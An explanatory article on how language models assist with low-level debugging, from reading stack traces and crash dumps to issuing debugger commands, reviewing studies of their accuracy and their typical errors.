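# Language models as debugging assistants: what works in low-level software analysis and where they fail

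## What a debugger shows and how a language model uses one

Debugging is finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Programmers mostly do this in source code, the text they write. Low-level debugging instead examines the processor's instructions and the bytes in memory. Programmers resort to it when a program in a language such as C crashes, when an operating system halts, or when they have no source code. Their main tool is a debugger, a program that can pause another program, print the contents of its memory and run it one instruction at a time. GDB and LLDB are common on Linux and macOS, and WinDbg is common on Windows.

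Since the early 2020s, programmers have also used large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with debugging. Debugger output is terse and takes practice to read, and a model can explain it in plain language. The model can also suggest the next command or, if connected to the debugger, run it.

### Registers, memory and the stack

A processor works on numbers in registers, a few dozen storage slots inside the chip. Everything else is in memory, a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. Programmers write addresses in hexadecimal (base sixteen) with the prefix 0x, so 0x10 is 16 and 0x18 is 24. A pointer is a value that gives the address of another piece of data. By convention, the pointer 0, called the null pointer, points to nothing.

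A running program keeps most of its working data in two regions, the stack and the heap. Each function call adds a frame to the stack, and returning from the function removes it. According to the GDB manual, the frame contains the location of the call, the arguments passed and the function's local variables. The heap holds data that has to outlast the function that created it. The program requests a block of heap memory and should free it when finished. Many crashes in C and C++ happen because code writes past the end of a block or keeps using one after freeing it.

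When a program stops, the debugger can print a stack trace, the list of function calls that were active at that moment. GDB prints one line per frame, starting with the current function, then its caller, and so on outward. The top line is often the wrong place to look for the bug. In the University of New South Wales course notes *GDB*, a student interrupts a program that is endlessly printing a linked list, and it stops inside a system routine that writes to the screen. That routine is unlikely to contain the bug, so the student looks further along the trace for a function from the program itself.

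The names in a trace come from symbols, data that map raw addresses to functions and source lines and describe variables and the layout of structures. Without symbols, the trace shows only raw addresses. Linux crash logs often give a function name and an offset but no source line, as in `vt_ioctl+0xda8/0x1482`, which means the processor was 0xda8 bytes into the function `vt_ioctl`, which is 0x1482 bytes long. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bug hunting* shows how GDB, given a kernel with debugging data, converts this into line 293 of a source file. The data must match the kernel that crashed, because another version may have different code at the same offset, and the debugger may then print a plausible but wrong line.

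### A failure at address 0x18

Suppose a program crashes on the instruction `mov rax, [rcx+0x18]`. This instruction adds 0x18 to the number in the register RCX and loads the eight bytes at the resulting address into the register RAX. The debugger shows that RCX holds 0, so the program crashed trying to read address 0x18, which the operating system does not let it access.

Programs rarely read address 0x18 on purpose. The address makes sense given how compilers handle structures, which group several fields under one name. Each field sits at a fixed distance from the start of the structure, so code reads a field by adding that distance to a pointer to the structure. Such code usually uses a register plus a small constant, and a 0 in the register means that the pointer to the structure was null. If the code had used the null pointer directly, the address would have been 0. Teaching notes from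 Awesome Embedded Learning Studio work through the same arithmetic for a Linux kernel crash at 0x30, where the field lies 0x30 bytes into a structure that had not been allocated.

With symbols, the debugger can name the field. For example, Microsoft's *Debugging a Stack Overflow* shows the layout of the structure that Windows keeps for each thread, with `SListFaultAddress` at offset 0x18. An analyst can use such a layout only after working out which type of structure RCX should have pointed to, since many structures have a field at that offset.

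Windows makes the lowest stretch of every process's memory inaccessible so that using a null pointer causes an immediate failure, as Microsoft's *What is an Access Violation?* explains. Microsoft's *Access Violation C0000005* gives the range for a null pointer as 0 to 0x10000. Linux on x86 processors prints "NULL pointer dereference" for a fault below one memory page, usually 4,096 bytes, and "paging request" for faults at higher addresses. The label depends only on the address, as shown by the line of kernel code that the developer Christophe Leroy quoted in a change to the kernel's own crash tests. If RCX had held a stray 8 and the instruction had added 0x10, the log would carry the same label even though the real fault was a corrupted pointer. The analyst therefore checks the register before trusting the label.

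A null pointer in RCX explains the crash but not how the pointer became null. Suppose the failing function is `print_label`, which receives a pointer to a customer record and reads the address field at offset 0x18. Its caller looked the customer up by number, found no match, and passed the resulting null pointer to `print_label` without checking it. The instruction in `print_label` is the crash site, where the failure became visible. The root cause, the mistake that led to the failure, is in the caller. An analyst finds it by going one frame out in the stack trace, reading the arguments there, and tracing where the value came from. The root cause may be even further back. For example, an import job could have dropped a customer record that should have been in the database.

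A null check at the top of `print_label` would stop this crash, and the program would then print labels with no address. Programmers often want such a check, but it doesn't fix the underlying mistake.

Sometimes the stack trace does not contain the root cause. Besides null pointers, the causes listed in Microsoft's guide include memory corruption, use of freed memory and, rarely, a flipped bit in a faulty memory chip. A function that overwrote a pointer belonging to other code may have returned long before the crash, so its frame would be missing from the trace.

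### Sanitizer reports and crash dumps

Sanitizers make the effect of a mistake visible sooner. The best known, AddressSanitizer, is a compiler option that adds a check around memory accesses and makes the program run about half as fast. The program halts at the first illegal access. The sample that comes with LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* is a four-line program that allocates an array of 100 integers on the heap, frees it and then reads one element. An ordinary run might finish without any error, but the sanitizer report contains stack traces for the illegal read, the earlier free and the original allocation.

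That is much more than a plain crash provides, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the program freed the array too early or read it too late. The line numbers can also be slightly off. The sample report puts the free on line 4, although the `delete` is on line 3, probably because a trace records the address a call will return to, and that address can belong to the next line.

Sanitizers need a specially built program, and LLVM's developers advise against running one in production. For a failure on a customer's machine, the usual evidence is a crash dump, a file that records memory and processor state at the moment of failure. A core dump covers one process, and a vmcore covers a Linux kernel. A kernel that has just crashed can't safely write its own dump, so Linux keeps a second, small kernel in reserved memory and boots it after the crash to save the dump. The dump is rarely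 complete. According to Rocky Linux's *Crash analysis*, the default settings leave out free memory, caches and the data of ordinary programs, which reduces the dump of a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory to between one and four gigabytes.

The example vmcore in Red Hat's *Analyzing a core dump* shows how an analyst reads one. The first six lines of the stack trace belong to the kernel's own handling of the fault. The seventh is the crash site, a function named `sysrq_handle_crash`, which wrote to address 0. The functions further out handle a write to a file, and the process is `bash`, a command shell. The list of open files shows the shell's output going to `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, a special file that lets an administrator crash the machine deliberately. The crash was therefore a test of the dump, triggered by a typed command, rather than a kernel bug. An analyst needs both the trace and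 the file list to reach that answer, because "NULL pointer" alone would suggest a programming error.

On a live program, an analyst can set a breakpoint, which halts execution at a chosen line, then change an input, run the program again and watch a value as it changes. A dump records a single moment. The analyst can inspect any byte it contains and follow pointers from one structure to the next, but can't run the program forward or backward. However, the dump doesn't change, and examining it does no harm. Red Hat urges caution when the same tool examines a running kernel, and Rocky Linux's guide warns that merely collecting diagnostics from a struggling system can bring it down again. A recording falls between a live program and a dump. Microsoft's *Install the Windows debugger* notes that WinDbg has Time Travel Debugging, which captures a run so that a programmer can replay it in either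 direction.

### Compiled code without its source

Reverse engineering means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Security analysts do it to understand malware, and companies do it to maintain old software whose source has been lost. Compiling removes comments and most names, and usually the types of variables too. A disassembler turns the compiled bytes back into processor instructions, one for one, and a decompiler produces approximate source code. Where the programmer wrote `customer->address`, a decompiler might give `*(a1 + 24)`, which is correct but doesn't show that the value is a customer's address. The kernel documentation works through an example by hand, using a crash log that contains a few dozen bytes of machine code around the fault. Disassembling them gives three loads in a row: the function's first argument, a field 8 bytes into it, and a field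 0x13c bytes into the result of the second load. A developer who knows the kernel's network structures recognises these as a packet, the socket it belongs to and the socket's options. That last step depends on knowledge that isn't in the bytes, and a model trained on a great deal of source code might help with it.

### Three ways a model takes part

In the simplest arrangement, a programmer pastes a stack trace and some source code into a chat window and asks what went wrong. The model has only what the programmer included. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes this copying as slow and liable to leave out important context. In the 0x18 crash, for example, a model without the value of RCX can only guess that the pointer was null.

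A model can also request tool runs in a loop. It replies with a structured request, often called a function call, that names a tool and its arguments. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, limits and instructions, runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model has an answer, and a model working this way is called an agent. *ChatDBG* (2024) added such a loop to existing debuggers. A programmer can type a question at the debugger's prompt, such as why a variable is null, and the model runs whatever debugger commands it chooses before it answers. The programmer can then type a command, ask something else or disagree with the answer.

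The model can also work alone. Somebody gives it a crash and asks for a diagnosis or a fix, and the loop runs until the model submits one or reaches its limit on time or steps. The machinery can be the same as in a debugging dialogue, but nobody looks at the intermediate steps, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Many developers now connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A developer wraps a tool once in an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can then send requests to the server and read the results.

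Language models can use some debuggers through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. LLDB now includes its own server, which offers the model one tool that accepts any command a person could type. LLDB's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes uses that range from recalling a single command to having an agent debug from start to finish. For Windows, the open-source project mcp-windbg's *MCP Server for WinDbg* runs the console version of WinDbg for the model and returns the output. It has eleven narrower tools for opening dumps, attaching to live targets and running commands. The project's listing in the Claude Marketplaces directory, *MCP Server for WinDbg Crash Analysis*, warns that the server is no "magical auto-fix" and points to an official server that Microsoft now ships with WinDbg. The listing also mentions a filter that can strip secrets from the output before it leaves the machine,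 which is useful because a dump is a copy of memory and may contain passwords.

Debugging takes many steps on the same program, so the server has to match each command to the right session. Both LLDB and mcp-windbg give each session an identifier that the model passes back with every command. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision, recommends this approach in general because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

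### Where the work can go wrong

Each stage has its own way of failing, and the crash in `print_label` can serve for most of them.

1. A model that explains the crash from its report and the source code may blame `print_label`, because the trace starts there. Naming the file, function or line that holds the root cause is known as fault localization, and here the right answer is the caller.
2. A model that issues debugger commands may ask for one that does not exist.
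3. Access to a debugger may not improve the answer. The model can spend its steps on pages of output and end up where the source code alone would have led it.
4. In a crash dump, the model may misread a real value, for instance by taking the wrong register for the customer pointer.
5. The fix may be a plausible patch, a change that stops the known crash and may leave the root cause in place, like the null check that yields blank labels.
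6. Given one function of compiled code, a model may describe it wrongly, or give it a convincing name that hides what the function does.
7. A whole program may have thousands of functions, and the model has to choose which to read and keep its earlier findings straight.
8. The person at the end may accept a fluent explanation that nobody has checked against the machine.

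## Explaining a crash from its report and the source code

In the simplest arrangement, the model reads a crash report, perhaps with some source code, and operates no debugger.

In an early example from March 2024, *Crash Dump Analysis Patterns (Part 291)*, Dmitry Vostokov of DumpAnalysis.org asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain two Windows stack traces line by line. One trace followed a request from an application down to a device driver, and GPT-4 gave a sound account of each layer. The other had 45 frames, and GPT-4 described six consecutive frames as repeated calls to a function that adds an update package, although two of the six belong to other functions. A reader could catch this error by checking the trace, but not from the explanation alone.

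A few days later, in *Crash Dump Analysis Patterns (Part 294)*, Vostokov gave GPT-4 several pages of output from `!analyze -v`, the WinDbg command that runs an automatic first analysis of a crash. GPT-4 picked out the driver `myfault.sys` and the process `notmyfault64.exe`, and concluded that somebody had crashed the machine on purpose as a test. That was a good inference, but GPT-4 also took the debugger's label for the crash, `unknown_function`, as a hint that the driver had followed an unexpected path. More likely, WinDbg had no function name to print because it couldn't load the driver's file, an error reported near the top of the output. Vostokov advised readers to double-check such summaries.

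### A test on 492 crash reports

Two posts are too few to show how often such explanations are right. In *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models*, Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2025) measured this on 492 real crash reports from eight large Java projects, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Hive. A Java stack trace normally includes function names and source lines, so these crashes are easier to read than most crashes in C. Many of the reports contained little besides the trace. Only about 40% included a guess at the cause, and 12% gave steps to reproduce the crash.

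The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, in two ways. In the single-prompt version, the model received the report and the source code of every function in the trace, and answered once. If the text was too long, the software dropped the frames farthest from the crash. In the agent version, the model read the code of the function that had raised the error, then requested functions that call it or that it calls. It continued until it had an explanation or ran out of useful functions. Both versions filled in a form at the end with the root cause, the suspected functions and a possible fix.

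One report, from the coordination service ZooKeeper, consisted of a title, a description that repeated the title, a log message and a trace. The agent version found that the code was trying to load security keys although nobody had set the properties that specify their location. It suggested setting those properties first.

Al Fahim and colleagues counted the model's answer as correct if it listed any function that the developers had changed in their fix. The single-prompt version succeeded on 198 crashes (40.2%) and the agent version on 212 (43.1%). The original reports seldom gave a location, so for comparison the researchers used each report's text as a query in a keyword search of the code. The search put a correct function first for 10.6% of the crashes. This comparison somewhat favors the model, which could list several functions, while only the search's top result counted. Counting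 the top five results raises the search's figure to 23.0%, still far below the model's.

The researchers also compared the suggested fixes with the developers' patches using CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 100% based on their words and symbols, their grammatical structure, and how values pass between variables. The average was 56.5% for the single prompt and 57.3% for the agent. Both averages leave out more than half of the reports because they cover only the crashes where the model had found a correct function. CodeBLEU also doesn't run the code, so it can give a high score to a fix that fails because one comparison is the wrong way round, or a low score to a correct fix written in another style.

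### Taking the crash site for the root cause

Both versions located the fault in 169 crashes. The single prompt alone located it in another 29, and the agent alone in another 43. Neither located it in the remaining 251, just over half of the total. The single prompt tended to miss faults outside the functions in the trace. The agent could reach those, but it sometimes hallucinated while searching and missed a function that the single prompt had found.

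In a manual check of 100 crashes, both the single prompt and the agent always named the function where the crash happened. The single prompt gave a complete root cause for only 46 of the crashes, and the agent for 58. In the other cases, the model stopped at the immediate cause, with an explanation such as "the program used a null object", and did not work out why the object was null.

The characteristic mistake in explaining a crash from its report is to blame the crash site instead of the root cause. This happens because the crash site appears in the report, usually on one of the first lines, while the root cause may not appear at all. Blaming `print_label` instead of its caller would be an example of this mistake.

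The agent's lead on root causes may be smaller than it appeared in the hand check. When the researchers had a language model grade all 492 crashes by the same criteria, it found a complete root cause in 34.4% of the single-prompt reports and 35.2% of the agent's. The model's grades agreed fairly well with people's on the 100 crashes that both graded, so it isn't clear which result to trust.

Counting the functions that developers changed is also a flawed measure because it assumes that they fixed the root cause. Sometimes they only add a check where the program failed, as in the patch for the ZooKeeper crash, which added null checks. In such cases, a model gets full credit for naming the crash site.

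### Adding logs, threads and more code

If the cause of a crash isn't in the trace, more evidence should help. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Holmes*, tested this on 73 crashes of the messaging app WeChat on iPhones. The app contains about 70 million lines of code, much of it in C, C++ and Objective-C, and its developers usually can't reproduce a crash that happened on a customer's phone. Two senior developers labelled each crash beforehand with the location of the mistake, which avoids the problem of treating the patch's location as the correct answer.

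Given only the raw stack trace and the error type, DeepSeek-V3.1 named the right function in 31 of the 73 cases (42.5%), close to the Java result. The full Holmes system also had the app's logs, the stack traces of other threads, processor registers and a tool for looking up any function in the code. It was right in 64 cases (87.6%). The code lookup contributed most, and without it accuracy fell to 68.5%.

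Logs mattered more for identifying the kind of error. Holmes picked the right label from a list of twenty error types, such as null pointer or buffer overflow, in 65.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% without logs and 35.6% for the model with only the trace. Li and colleagues call this "root cause" accuracy, but identifying the type of error is narrower than explaining how it came about.

Even with all this evidence, Holmes sometimes mistook the crash site for the cause. In one case, a buffer overflow had corrupted memory earlier, but Holmes identified only the invalid access that followed. In another, it analyzed only the crashing thread, missed an inconsistency that had developed over time, and diagnosed a bad pointer instead of a broken assertion.

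*CLEW* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) builds the search for an earlier cause into its procedure. It uses fixed rules to match log messages and stack frames to the functions that could have produced them, then instructs an agent to trace backward from up to three of those functions. In one example, a log from the job scheduler Airflow shows a task being rescheduled, but the fault is in a separate check that decides when the task may run again.

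For 77.3% of 150 issue reports from Python projects, CLEW's first answer was a function that the fix had changed. LocAgent, an agent that searches the code without these log matches, reached 72.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. CLEW was more clearly ahead on speed, taking 60 seconds per case over the whole benchmark, compared with 219 for LocAgent.

### Finding the fault in the Linux kernel

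Bugs are harder to find in the kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and bug reports that often describe only a symptom. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming System Complexity*, collected 250 kernel bugs that users had reported and developers had fixed. About 15% were crashes, and the rest included power and network problems. The researchers ran three existing agents on these bugs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. SWE-agent did best at finding the right file, naming it first in 41.6% of cases (its Top-1 accuracy). For functions, the best Top-1 accuracy among the three was 9.8%.

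The agents often found the right directory but picked the wrong file in it. For one bug involving a laptop's battery and charger status, they chose the battery and charger drivers. The fault was in another driver in that directory, the one for the embedded controller, which the other two depend on.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, LinuxFL+, expands an agent's answer and reranks it. It makes three ranked lists of files. The first draws on all the files in the directories the agent chose. For the second, the model proposes as many causes as it can and a file for each. The third repeats this after the model is given old messages from the kernel developers' mailing list. Each file's score is the sum of 1/rank across the lists, so a file ranked first on one list, fourth on another and absent from the third scores 1.25. The model then reorders the merged list. LinuxFL+ raised SWE-agent's accuracy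 from 41.6% to 52.4% for files and from 8.9% to 13.8% for functions.

Engineers have built simpler tools of this kind for their own work. *Decoding Kernel Callstacks with MCP Tools* (Guo, 2025) presents an agent that fetches the source code for each frame of a kernel trace, then searches a database of past kernel changes for a fix. In the demonstration, it found the right patch, which Guo had written. Matching a crash to a known fix is useful to someone running an older kernel, but the demonstration didn't test the agent on a new bug.

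### A crash whose report omits the faulty function

*KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) works through a crash in ext4, a widely used Linux filesystem. The crash report places the failure in `ext4_es_cache_extent`, where a failed consistency check made the kernel stop itself. The stack trace shows a directory lookup. The root cause is in `__ext4_fill_super`, which sets up the filesystem at mount time. That function had finished before the lookup began, so neither its name nor its source file appears in the report.

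The list of system calls, the requests that the test program made to the kernel, shows that the program had mounted a disk image. The kernel log records a checksum failure during the mount, in `ext4_check_descriptors`, which `__ext4_fill_super` calls. Together they suggest that the kernel accepted a corrupted disk image and ran into the bad data later.

To use a log line, a system needs to know which code printed it, and most log lines don't include the function's name. The kernel's basic printing function is `printk`, but programmers wrap it in many other functions and macros (shorthand that the compiler expands into longer code). KernelDiag finds everything that uses `printk` directly, then everything that uses those, and so on. For example, it finds that `invalfc`, whose name doesn't suggest printing, leads to `printk` through `errorfc`, `__plog` and `logfc`. It can then trace a message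 such as "Unknown subsys name" to the line of source code that produced it.

A separate agent then reads each of the three kinds of evidence. The system-call agent infers which kernel functions the program's system calls probably triggered. The log agent starts from an error message and works backward to the earliest sign of trouble. The report agent starts from the crash site and determines which rule the code broke there. All three can look up complete functions, macros and structure definitions, and can check the kernel's build settings to rule out code that the crashed kernel didn't contain.

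Each agent records its findings as an evidence graph rather than prose. A node represents an operation, a piece of data or a rule the code should obey, and an edge links a cause to its effect or an item to another that depends on it. Every node lists a file, a function and a range of lines, so KernelDiag can match nodes from different agents that refer to the same code. Another agent uses the graphs to separate files where the fault probably began from files that only passed it on. KernelDiag then ranks the functions in and around those files, and a final agent writes the explanation.

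### How often KernelDiag is right

Wang and colleagues ran KernelDiag with DeepSeek-V3 on 279 kernel crashes from KGYM, a collection also used to test automatic patches. They compared it with LinuxFL+ and with Agentless, which narrows down the code in fixed stages. A crash counts as having no hint if the name of the faulty file or function appears nowhere in the evidence. The table gives Top-1 accuracy.

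| Crashes | KernelDiag | LinuxFL+ | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, all 279 | 65.95% | 51.61% | 50.18% |
| Files, 35 without a hint | 31.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Functions, all 279 | 33.33% | 26.52% | 27.96% |
| Functions, 115 without a hint | 5.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Files, 50 newer crashes | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Functions, 50 newer crashes | 48% | 30% | 38% |

The two rival systems were designed to read only the crash report, while KernelDiag also had the logs and system calls, so part of its lead comes from better evidence. Wang and colleagues tested variations that help separate the effect of the evidence from that of the system's design. A single agent with all the evidence reached 57.0% accuracy for files and 31.9% for functions, so the specialised agents and their graphs added about nine points for files and little more than one for functions. The crash report can mislead, but the diagnosis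 still depends on it, as accuracy for functions fell to 7.2% without it.

The cases without a hint are the hardest test of whether a system can find a bug away from the crash site. LinuxFL+ and Agentless never ranked the right file or function first. KernelDiag ranked the right function first in 6 of 115 cases, which makes its success on the ext4 crash unusual. The right function was among its first ten answers in 34.8% of these cases, against 17.4% for Agentless and 12.2% for LinuxFL+. A developer might still find a list of ten useful, though most of the lists didn't contain the right function.

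Developers had fixed all the KGYM bugs by 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, so the model might have seen some of the fixes in training. To check this, the researchers tested KernelDiag on 50 crashes reported and fixed after March 2025. It did better on these than on the older ones, which is good evidence that it doesn't rely on remembered fixes. However, the newer set was also easier, since the faulty function's name was missing from the evidence in 24% of its crashes, compared with 41% of the older ones. Models much stronger than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o now exist and would probably raise all of the reported success rates.

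### A clear explanation can still be wrong

A tool can find the right function and still explain the crash incorrectly. For the ext4 crash, KernelDiag concluded that the kernel kept mounting the disk despite bad checksums in one of the filesystem's tables. But according to the developers' patch, a corrupted superblock, the filesystem's main record, could switch on a flag that made the kernel skip some of its safety checks. A developer who followed KernelDiag's explanation would open the right function but might fix the wrong check.

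A model can write a coherent account of how a fault spread from a function that had nothing to do with it, so you can't tell from the quality of the writing whether the model chose the right function. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grade KernelDiag's explanations from 1 to 5. For agreement with the actual patch, the explanations averaged 3.65 when KernelDiag had chosen the right function and 2.48 when it had chosen a wrong one. For clarity, they averaged 4.28 and 4.18, a difference that was not statistically significant.

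Sometimes the available evidence doesn't record a step needed to explain the crash. In one crash that KernelDiag failed to diagnose, the report showed an illegal memory read in code for the processor's performance counters, but the real fault was in the code that resizes the text console. After a failed resize, the console could keep its old numbers of rows and columns, and a later subtraction then produced an enormous size instead of a negative one. The system calls and the log both pointed to a change in the screen settings, which KernelDiag identified, but none of its inputs recorded the bad subtraction. Wang and colleagues suggest capturing such steps by setting breakpoints or adding log messages in suspicious functions, which requires running the program again.

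## Letting the model issue debugger commands

Breakpoints might have caught the bad subtraction that KernelDiag missed, though using them requires someone to operate a debugger. A model can do this too, but it may choose the wrong commands.

### How ChatDBG runs a command

*ChatDBG* connects GPT-4 to LLDB and to Pdb, Python's built-in debugger, and offers some of its features in GDB and WinDbg. Ordinary debugger commands go straight to the debugger. ChatDBG treats any other text as a question, and the first question starts a chat with the model.

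One example, based on real student mistakes, is a script that draws five random samples from a list of red and blue marbles and should compute the proportion of blue in each. The script checks that the result, `stats`, has five entries. This check fails, and the programmer asks why.

ChatDBG's first prompt begins with instructions that name two functions the model can call. The `debug` function runs one of five listed Pdb commands: print the stack, move up a frame, move down a frame, print an expression, or list source code. The `info` function returns the documentation for a name in the program, plus its source code if the name isn't from a library. The instructions also ask the model to explain how each relevant variable got its value, to continue until it reaches the root cause, and to finish with either a fix or up to three suggestions for further debugging.

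A more detailed stack trace than usual follows the instructions. Each frame includes at least ten lines of source code and the types and values of its variables. ChatDBG leaves out frames from libraries and abbreviates long lists and deeply nested objects. The rest of the prompt contains the program's inputs, the error message, any debugger commands the programmer has already typed, with their output, and the question. If an assertion has failed, ChatDBG tells the model that the assertion is correct, so that the model looks for the mistake elsewhere.

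The model replies with a request such as `debug("p len(stats)")`. ChatDBG runs `p len(stats)` in Pdb, shows the programmer the output and sends it to the model. In the example, the output was 150. The model then looked up the sampling function and the source of `proportion_blue`. It found that `proportion_blue` returned the whole sample instead of a proportion, so five samples of 30 marbles each had produced 150 entries. The model proposed a corrected function, and control went back to the programmer.

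A debugger command can do damage, because printing an expression may call a function that deletes a file. ChatDBG therefore checks each command before running it. In Python, a command may call only functions from a list that the user can edit. In C and C++, ChatDBG rejects every command that calls a function, because it is harder to know what the function will do. Users can turn the check off on an isolated machine. The check only looks for dangerous commands, so a misspelled command still reaches the debugger.

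### How well ChatDBG did

The developers tested ChatDBG on 22 buggy Python programs from two introductory courses, running each one ten times. The programs were unpublished, so GPT-4 can't have seen them in training. A run succeeded if the answer accurately explained the error and gave a fix the programmer could carry out, judged by criteria set in advance for each program.

When the programmer asked only "why?", ChatDBG succeeded in 57% of runs. Asking about the specific failure, such as why the program couldn't sample 100 rows, raised this to 67%. A second message asking the model to continue its reasoning and supply a fix, without indicating whether the first answer was right, raised it to 85%. The first answer took about 25 seconds and cost about 12 cents.

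The model issued between 0 and 12 commands per run. One command, `slice`, made a large difference for the 14 programs that were notebooks, in which a programmer runs blocks of code separately and often out of order. ChatDBG adds `slice` to collect the earlier blocks that affected a given variable. Without it, letting the model issue commands rarely helped with notebooks.

The C and C++ test used eight real programs of between 700 and 59,000 lines, again with ten runs each. The suggested fix addressed the root cause in 36% of runs and only the immediate cause of the crash in another 55%. One program crashed on a null pointer after invalid input corrupted a data structure. ChatDBG identified the pointer but usually suggested skipping it, much like the null check in `print_label`. The sample is small, and the fixes are public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them.

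### Passing any command to WinDbg

ChatDBG's prompt lists the Pdb commands that the model may use, whereas the mcp-windbg server, according to its project page, accepts any command. Opening a dump triggers an automatic analysis that returns the output of `!analyze -v` with the stacks, loaded modules and threads. The model can then send any command as text, and the server passes it to CDB, the console debugger for ordinary programs, or KD, the Windows kernel debugger.

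The model therefore depends largely on what it learned about WinDbg in training. It has to know that `lm` lists the loaded modules, `kb` prints a stack trace and `!heap` examines the heap. WinDbg has a very large number of commands, and many come from extensions, separate libraries that the debugger loads when needed. The project also offers optional guides for common jobs such as analyzing a dump, which may fill some gaps in the model's knowledge.

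The server interrupts any command that runs past its time limit and resynchronizes the session, so that the next command doesn't receive output from the interrupted one. It also has an optional filter for secrets, which protects private data but, unlike ChatDBG's check, isn't meant to block dangerous commands.

### Three kinds of wrong command

A hallucinated command is one that the debugger doesn't have. The model may have combined the names of two real commands or guessed a name that sounds right. Models also hallucinate the names of an agent's tools. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, found that models repeatedly called a tool named `search_replace` when the real one was `replace_text`. They registered the wrong name as an alias for the real tool, and the calls began to work. This fix works only when the model's intention is clear and a tool for it exists.

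The second kind is a real command in the wrong form or the wrong place. For example, `info registers` prints the registers in GDB, but the LLDB command is `register read`. A valid command can also fail because of where the model uses it. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which a model tried to set a breakpoint on line 25 of a Python program. The attempt failed because that line was blank, and the model set the breakpoint on line 26 instead.

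The third kind is a valid command that inspects something other than what the model intended. Suppose a model investigating the `print_label` crash tries to check what the customer lookup returned, but runs `p customer` without first moving to the caller's frame. If both functions have a variable with that name, GDB prints the one in `print_label` and reports no error.

Error messages usually expose the first two kinds. A debugger checks each line of input against its list of commands, the program's symbols and the state of the session. If it can't carry out the command, it returns an error, which the model reads on its next turn and can act on. But the debugger has no record of why the model issued the command, so the output of a valid command looks the same whether or not it is relevant to the question. The mistake shows only when someone compares the output with the question.

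Even for the first two kinds, the message can be missing or unclear. The letter `p` prints a value in GDB but executes the next step in WinDbg, so a GDB command issued in WinDbg can move the program forward without an error message. WinDbg prints the same message, that it found no such export, for an invented extension command and for a real one whose library isn't loaded. The model can't tell from that message whether to abandon the command or load the library.

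### Five procedures from ChatGPT

Language models also give ordinary users valid commands that check the wrong thing. In March 2026 Howard Oakley, who writes about macOS, examined five procedures that ChatGPT had suggested for checking a Mac for malware, and found that none did what ChatGPT claimed. He published the results in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* The procedures used system commands typed into a terminal rather than a debugger, but the same three kinds of error apply.

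ChatGPT said the first command would use Apple's internal security logs to show whether macOS had ever detected malware on the Mac. No such logs exist. The command searches only the last 30 days of the general system log, and on Oakley's test machine that log had complete records for only about the last four days. The search returned 1,505 entries, far too many to answer the question.

The second command searched the same log over 365 days for signs that the system had removed malware. ChatGPT added that no output would mean no malware had been removed in the last year. But the log no longer held most of that year's entries, so an empty result would prove almost nothing. This is worse than an error message, because a user who sees a clean result has no reason to check further.

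The fourth command was meant to check that the Mac's malware definitions were current. It searched the list of installed software for lines containing "xprotect", the name of Apple's malware scanner. Those lines don't include dates or version numbers, so the output can't show whether the definitions are current. On one of Oakley's Macs, the output was 6,528 lines long.

The third command contains an error of the second kind, which Oakley doesn't mention. As printed in his post, it begins with the option `--predicate`, without the `log show` that should come before it. A terminal would reject the line, so a user would at least know something was wrong. For the fifth procedure, ChatGPT offered a command that lists the scanner's modules to confirm that the system's security was intact, but listing the modules doesn't show whether they are working.

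These are five suggestions from one conversation, chosen because they were bad, so they can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.

### How often models get commands wrong

None of the studies reviewed here reports how often current models issue invalid debugger commands. *ChatDBG* reports the number of commands per run but not how many failed. Wang and colleagues name invalid commands as one of two main problems when a model uses Pdb directly, but they count only the types of action their agent took. Magnuson and colleagues describe wrong tool names as a recurring failure but don't give a number.

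In *Debug2Fix*, Garg and Huang (2026) sorted 50 failed attempts by an agent that used GPT-5 and a Java debugger to fix bugs. In 18 cases the debugging session never started, often because the project didn't build. In 17, the debugger gave the right answer but the agent wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. The rest involved difficult bugs, server errors, or an agent that read the code instead of running it. No category covers invalid commands, but the agent used four simple debugging tools rather than typing raw commands, so it had few opportunities to make up an invalid one.

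Engineers evidently expect models to issue invalid debugger commands. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer between the model and GDB to catch hallucinated commands, and *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) lists invalid commands and lengthy output as problems that such systems must guard against.

A rate of invalid commands would also leave out the third kind of error, since commands with that error run normally. To count these errors, a researcher would have to read each session and judge what the model was trying to find out.

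### Why stepping line by line is expensive

People often step through a program one line at a time, which takes one keystroke per line. An agent has to run the model for every command, and the model usually has to process the whole conversation again. If each step adds 500 tokens (word fragments), the debugging record contains 15,000 tokens after 30 steps, but the model has processed 500 + 1,000 + ... + 15,000 = 232,500 tokens in total. If a single command returned the same 15,000 tokens, the model would process them once before its next action. AI companies often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost but not the number of steps.

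*debug-gym* (2025), a test environment for debugging agents, found that calls to Pdb are short and add few tokens. The problem is that the output can be very long and the agent needs many turns.

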